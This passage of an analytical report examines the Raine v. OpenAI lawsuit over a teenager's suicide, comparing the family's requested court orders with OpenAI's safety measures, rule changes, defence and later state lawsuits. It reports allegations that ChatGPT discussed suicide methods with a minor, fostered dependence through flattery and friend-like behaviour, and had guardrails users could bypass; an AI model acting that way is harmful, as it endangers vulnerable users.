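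Their complaint has some merit, because routing applied to everyone, including adults who were in no danger. But adults can be at risk of suicide too. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) notes that users had complained in August that GPT-5 lacked conversational warmth, and that the Raines blamed such warmth for their son's death. Accurate age prediction could ease the conflict by letting OpenAI apply stricter rules only to teenagers. It would not satisfy the Raines, who asked for court orders that also cover adults.

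### The eight orders compared with the measures of 29 September

On the day the parental controls launched, OpenAI had fully met none of the eight orders the Raines requested and had partly met two, both concerning parents. No court had issued these orders, so "unmet" in the table means only that OpenAI had not done what the family asked.

| Order sought | Status on 29 September 2025 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
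| (a) Age verification for all users | Unmet | OpenAI had announced age prediction but not launched it, and planned to ask for identity documents only in some cases. |
| (b) Parental consent and parental controls | Partly met | Parents could use the controls if the teenager agreed to link accounts. A minor could still use ChatGPT without a parent's consent. |
| (c) Automatic end to conversations about self-harm or suicide methods | Unmet | Safety routing could switch the model, but the conversation continued. |
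| (d) Reports to parents whenever a minor expresses suicidal thoughts | Partly met | Alerts went only to parents with a linked account, and only if a reviewer saw signs of acute distress. |
| (e) Refusals that no user can get around | Unmet | OpenAI trained its models to refuse self-harm instructions, but said that users could bypass its guardrails. |
| (f) Prominent warnings about psychological dependency | Unmet | ChatGPT had reminders to take breaks during long sessions, but OpenAI had announced no warning about dependency. |
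| (g) No marketing to minors without safety disclosures | Unmet | OpenAI told parents about the limits of its guardrails in a blog post, but made no commitment about marketing. |
| (h) Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | Unmet | OpenAI consulted outside experts and state attorneys general, but gave no one the job of auditing its compliance. |

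## October 2025 to December 2026: looser rules for adults, OpenAI's defence and later teen protections

### Altman's posts of October 2025

Two weeks after OpenAI launched the parental controls, Altman announced that it would loosen ChatGPT's rules. In a post on X on 14 October 2025, he wrote that the company had made the chatbot "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He wrote that OpenAI had now "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* reported the post the same day.

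Altman said that within weeks, a new version of ChatGPT would let people choose a personality closer to what they had liked about GPT-4o. It could respond in a very human-like way or "act like a friend". He said OpenAI would also allow erotica for verified adults in December, as it extended its age checks.

Most of the reaction was about the erotica. Altman posted the next day that it was only one example of giving adults more freedom, and that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He repeated that for teenagers the company would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, reported doubts that the age checks would work. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted that parents would not trust them and that the plan could "backfire hard". OpenAI told Nolan that it was building age prediction for this purpose, but the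 rollout began on 20 January 2026, after the December date Altman had given for erotica.

The new personality matters more to the Raines' case than the erotica does. Altman reserved erotica for verified adults but gave no age limit for a chatbot that acts like a friend, and human-like mannerisms and flattery are two of the five features the family blames for Adam's dependence. He wrote that ChatGPT would act this way only if the user wanted it to. That condition does little to prevent dependence, because a lonely person is more likely to want a chatbot that acts like a friend. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan that the announcement might be a signal to users who had been demanding this kind of chatbot. Almost 6,000 people had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o.

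Altman's post gave no figures to support his claim about mental health. OpenAI's test results, published on 27 October, showed that the default model had improved greatly, though problems remained.

### Edelson's reply

Later that month, Edelson said on *Fox & Friends*, "They’ve not fixed the problem. They’re making it worse," according to Fox News' *Lawsuit claims OpenAI loosed rules on suicide talk before teen's death*. He argued that Altman wanted to introduce erotica "so that you’re even more dependent on it".

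The first half of Edelson's claim is easier to defend than the second. OpenAI's tests still found unsatisfactory answers, but fewer than before, so ChatGPT's default model was getting better at these conversations. But Edelson was predicting the effects of looser rules. His prediction about dependence is plausible for adults, but erotica would reach a teenager only if the age check failed.

OpenAI told Fox News that minors "deserve strong protections, especially in sensitive moments". It listed crisis hotlines, safety routing, break reminders, parental controls and a new default model that was better at detecting distress. None of this addressed Edelson's other accusation on the programme, that OpenAI had weakened its rules on suicide before Adam died.

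### The amended complaint

That accusation is the main addition in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* of October 2025. The lawyers compare three versions of the rules that OpenAI wrote for ChatGPT's behaviour:

- **July 2022:** The guidelines listed self-harm among the kinds of inappropriate content that ChatGPT should refuse, with an answer such as "I can't answer that."
- **8 May 2024:** Five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced the guidelines with a document called the Model Spec. ChatGPT was now to help people with mental health problems "feel heard and understood", point them towards support and supply crisis resources. It was not to "change or quit the conversation".
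- **12 February 2025:** OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put them in a section on risky situations, where ChatGPT was to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". It still had to avoid encouraging or enabling self-harm.

The lawyers argue that OpenAI made both changes to keep people talking. They say that after the second change, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and his messages about self-harm increased tenfold.

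The quoted rules are good evidence that OpenAI's approach changed, but the lawyers overstate how strict it had been. The 2022 guidelines define self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it, which does not clearly cover a person saying they feel suicidal. OpenAI also says it had been training its models since early 2023 to respond to such people with sympathy and refer them to help. If so, ChatGPT was already doing more than refusing to engage before May 2024. Edelson told *Fox & Friends* that there had been "a hard stop", but a user can continue the conversation after a refusal.

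The lawyers have little direct evidence of the motive either. They allege that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after May 2024, but they do so "on information and belief", meaning that they expect to prove the claim but do not yet have first-hand knowledge of it. There is also a respectable clinical reason for telling a chatbot not to abandon someone in distress, as the psychologist Ursula Whiteside argued. But she also wants chatbots to refuse to give information about suicide methods, which ChatGPT allegedly failed to do with Adam.

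The February change cannot explain how Adam's conversations became dangerous. By the lawyers' account, he first brought up suicide in December 2024, and ChatGPT was discussing methods with him by January. The change may have allowed those conversations to continue, or he may have used ChatGPT more because his condition was worsening. The May 2024 rules fit the timeline better, since they applied throughout the months he used ChatGPT regularly.

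Even with these weaknesses, the history supports Edelson's argument about trust. OpenAI rewrote its rules on suicide twice in about nine months, and no outside body had to approve the changes. It could relax the new safeguards just as easily, but a court order requiring them would be harder to reverse. Altman's post of 14 October, which the lawyers call a "public victory lap", announced another loosening less than two months after the Raines sued.

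The lawyers also dismissed OpenAI's new measures as "cosmetic". Their best argument was that parental controls and advisers do not change how ChatGPT responds when someone mentions suicide, and that OpenAI had not restored its old refusal rule. They also pointed out that none of the eight members of OpenAI's expert council specialised in suicide prevention or acute mental health care. They were wrong to say that the parental controls do not alert parents when a child discusses self-harm, because OpenAI had launched distress alerts for linked accounts about three weeks earlier. They were also wrong to say that OpenAI had placed no restrictions on minors, because teenagers' linked accounts already had content limits.

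### OpenAI's defence

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people around him before he died and that they ignored him. It added that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used the chatbot, and had looked for information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

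Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", according to Claims Journal. He was most struck by the argument that Adam had broken the company's terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

The 100 referrals are relevant, but they don't contradict the Raines' account. By his parents' count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, so ChatGPT could have referred him to help on about half of those occasions and still given him harmful answers. Under the Model Spec, it was supposed to offer crisis resources and also stay in the conversation. What Adam said about other people may mean that they share responsibility for his death, but it also suggests that a direct warning to his parents might have achieved something his own attempts to get help had not.

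OpenAI's most serious argument rests on Adam Raine's earlier risk factors. The amended complaint itself contains a message in which he said he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This makes it harder to prove that GPT-4o caused his death, although a product can contribute to a death without being its only cause. It also makes the design of the safeguards more important, because people already at risk are the ones who need them.

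Edelson has the stronger argument about the terms of use. OpenAI had written instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to people with suicidal thoughts, so it expected such conversations and wanted the model to continue them. Distress alerts would make little sense if OpenAI believed that its terms kept teenagers from having these conversations.

### GPT-4o's retirement

OpenAI announced at the end of January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, almost five months after Edelson demanded its withdrawal. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026), Meetali Jain called this "an important victory" for the families. She also said it was "no coincidence" that the announcement came a day before a California judge allowed 13 lawsuits over the model to proceed together.

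The timing is weaker evidence than Jain suggests, because OpenAI had filed a brief in favour of combining the lawsuits and so had no obvious need to distract from that decision. Companies regularly replace old models, so retiring GPT-4o isn't an admission that it was defective. But OpenAI did what Edelson had asked and ChatGPT kept running without GPT-4o, which makes it harder to argue that his demand was impractical.

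Edelson continued to attack OpenAI's judgement in new lawsuits. On 29 April 2026 his firm filed seven lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old ChatGPT user killed eight people. Edelson PC (2026) alleges that OpenAI's software flagged the user's account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, and that a safety team urged the company's leaders to notify the police. The leaders allegedly overruled the team and only deactivated the account. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman has apologised.

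These events began before OpenAI introduced distress alerts and concern violence against others, so they don't show how well the alerts work. But the alerts rely on a similar process, in which software flags a user, employees review the case and the company decides whether to tell anyone. If the allegation is true, detection and human review worked, and the failure came at the last step.

### Age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens

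Age prediction became more important on 18 August 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens for users aged 13 to 17. According to So (2026), in *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI automatically moves users to this version if they say they are minors or its software flags them as minors. OpenAI does not require proof of age.

ChatGPT for Teens restricts content about suicide, self-harm, romance and sex. OpenAI launched it 11 months after Altman promised, in September 2025, that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with minors. OpenAI also designed the chatbot not to form personal connections with teenagers or suggest that it is conscious and has feelings. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, said staff had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to develop a relationship with the chatbot.

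This is the closest OpenAI has come to addressing the Raines' criticism of the design itself. Earlier measures mostly added settings and alerts around the model, while this one changes how the model behaves towards a teenager. It doesn't require a parent to do anything first, so it could have helped someone like Adam, whose age was on record. For a teenager who gives fewer clues about their age, the protection depends on how accurate the age estimate is.

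Some protections still require a linked parent account. Brendan Bouffard, a lawyer at Fairplay, objected that the teen version leaves ChatGPT's long-term memory on unless a parent restricts it, and called the lack of automatic protections "a major gap in safety". Memory is one of the features the Raines say made Adam dependent. Parents also have to set quiet hours themselves, and distress alerts can only go to a parent whose account is linked.

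Jain asked OpenAI to explain how it would implement the safeguards and to commit to independent testing. According to So, she argued that nobody could hold AI companies to their promises while the companies policed themselves. Her group, as co-counsel for the Raines, had asked the court for an independent monitor a year earlier.

A lawsuit that Jain's group filed in October 2026 concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts from late March and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). By the time he died, OpenAI had introduced parental controls and safety routing, started rolling out age prediction and announced GPT-4o's retirement,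 but ChatGPT for Teens did not launch until four months later.

These are allegations, and one case can't show how often the safeguards fail. But if they are accurate, they support Edelson's claim that OpenAI had not fixed the problem. They also illustrate the limits of optional controls, because parents who aren't worried about ChatGPT have little reason to link an account. His father said the family was "not worried" about it.

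### What changed in the comparison with the eight orders

Two rows of the September 2025 comparison changed in substance, though neither order is fully met:

| Order sought | September 2025 | After August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Age verification for all users | Unmet. OpenAI had only announced age prediction. | Still unmet. OpenAI estimates users' ages but does not require everyone to prove them. |
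| (e) Refusals that no user can get around | Unmet. | Partly met for teenagers. The teen version restricts suicide and self-harm content, but only for users whom OpenAI identifies as minors. |

OpenAI still only partly met the two orders on parental consent and reports to parents, because linking accounts remained voluntary. ChatGPT for Teens also addresses emotional dependence, the subject of order (f), but it changes the chatbot's behaviour instead of displaying the warning that the Raines requested.

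### The state lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by answering OpenAI's web page on parental controls with "Not so." The state argues that OpenAI tells families ChatGPT is safe for teenagers while leaving account linking voluntary and sending alerts only in "limited situations".

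Florida describes the parental controls more accurately than the Raines do in their amended complaint, because it acknowledges that alerts exist for linked accounts. But its lawyers wrote that the free version of ChatGPT has no "gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever". OpenAI does not verify everyone's age, but age prediction is a form of gatekeeping, and OpenAI had started rolling it out more than four months earlier. The state's account of Adam's death comes from the Raines' original complaint, so it adds no independent evidence about his case.

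Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. They also say that some guardrails are easy to get around and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. The suits share the same lawyers and long identical passages, so they are more like one argument filed in eight courts than separate investigations. OpenAI replied that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on rules for all AI companies.

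Oregon followed on 17 November with a claim for $2.035 billion. Its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said OpenAI knows ChatGPT is harming children and "has failed to meaningfully fix their dangerous platform", according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). Edelson had said nearly the same thing on television a year earlier. Rayfield does not stand to earn a fee from the case, but he is an elected politician and used the lawsuit to launch a child safety campaign.

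The Raines have to connect a defect to Adam's death, whereas the states mainly argue that OpenAI's product doesn't match its promises. Every new safety announcement therefore gives the states another promise to test against ChatGPT's behaviour. OpenAI's warnings that its guardrails are "not foolproof" should help its defence if parents saw them.

### Where the Raine case stands

In an order dated 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated *Raine v. OpenAI* with 11 other lawsuits from around California (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Jain had counted 13 lawsuits in all, but Murphy left one out because he had no evidence that its lawyers had given proper notice.

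The Raines, who had filed first and had more to lose from waiting, opposed coordinating the cases, while OpenAI supported it. Tech Justice Law Project, which had helped the Raines file their suit, was among the firms that requested coordination on behalf of other families. They argued that a single proceeding would avoid duplicated work and inconsistent rulings. The judge also paused all the cases until a trial judge took over, so the parties could not file motions over evidence or challenge each other's pleadings.

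The February order set no trial date. By 1 December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, The San Francisco Focal reported. The two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability. A ruling in OpenAI's favour would badly weaken the Raines' design defect claims but would not necessarily end their request for the eight orders, which depends on the Unfair Competition Law.
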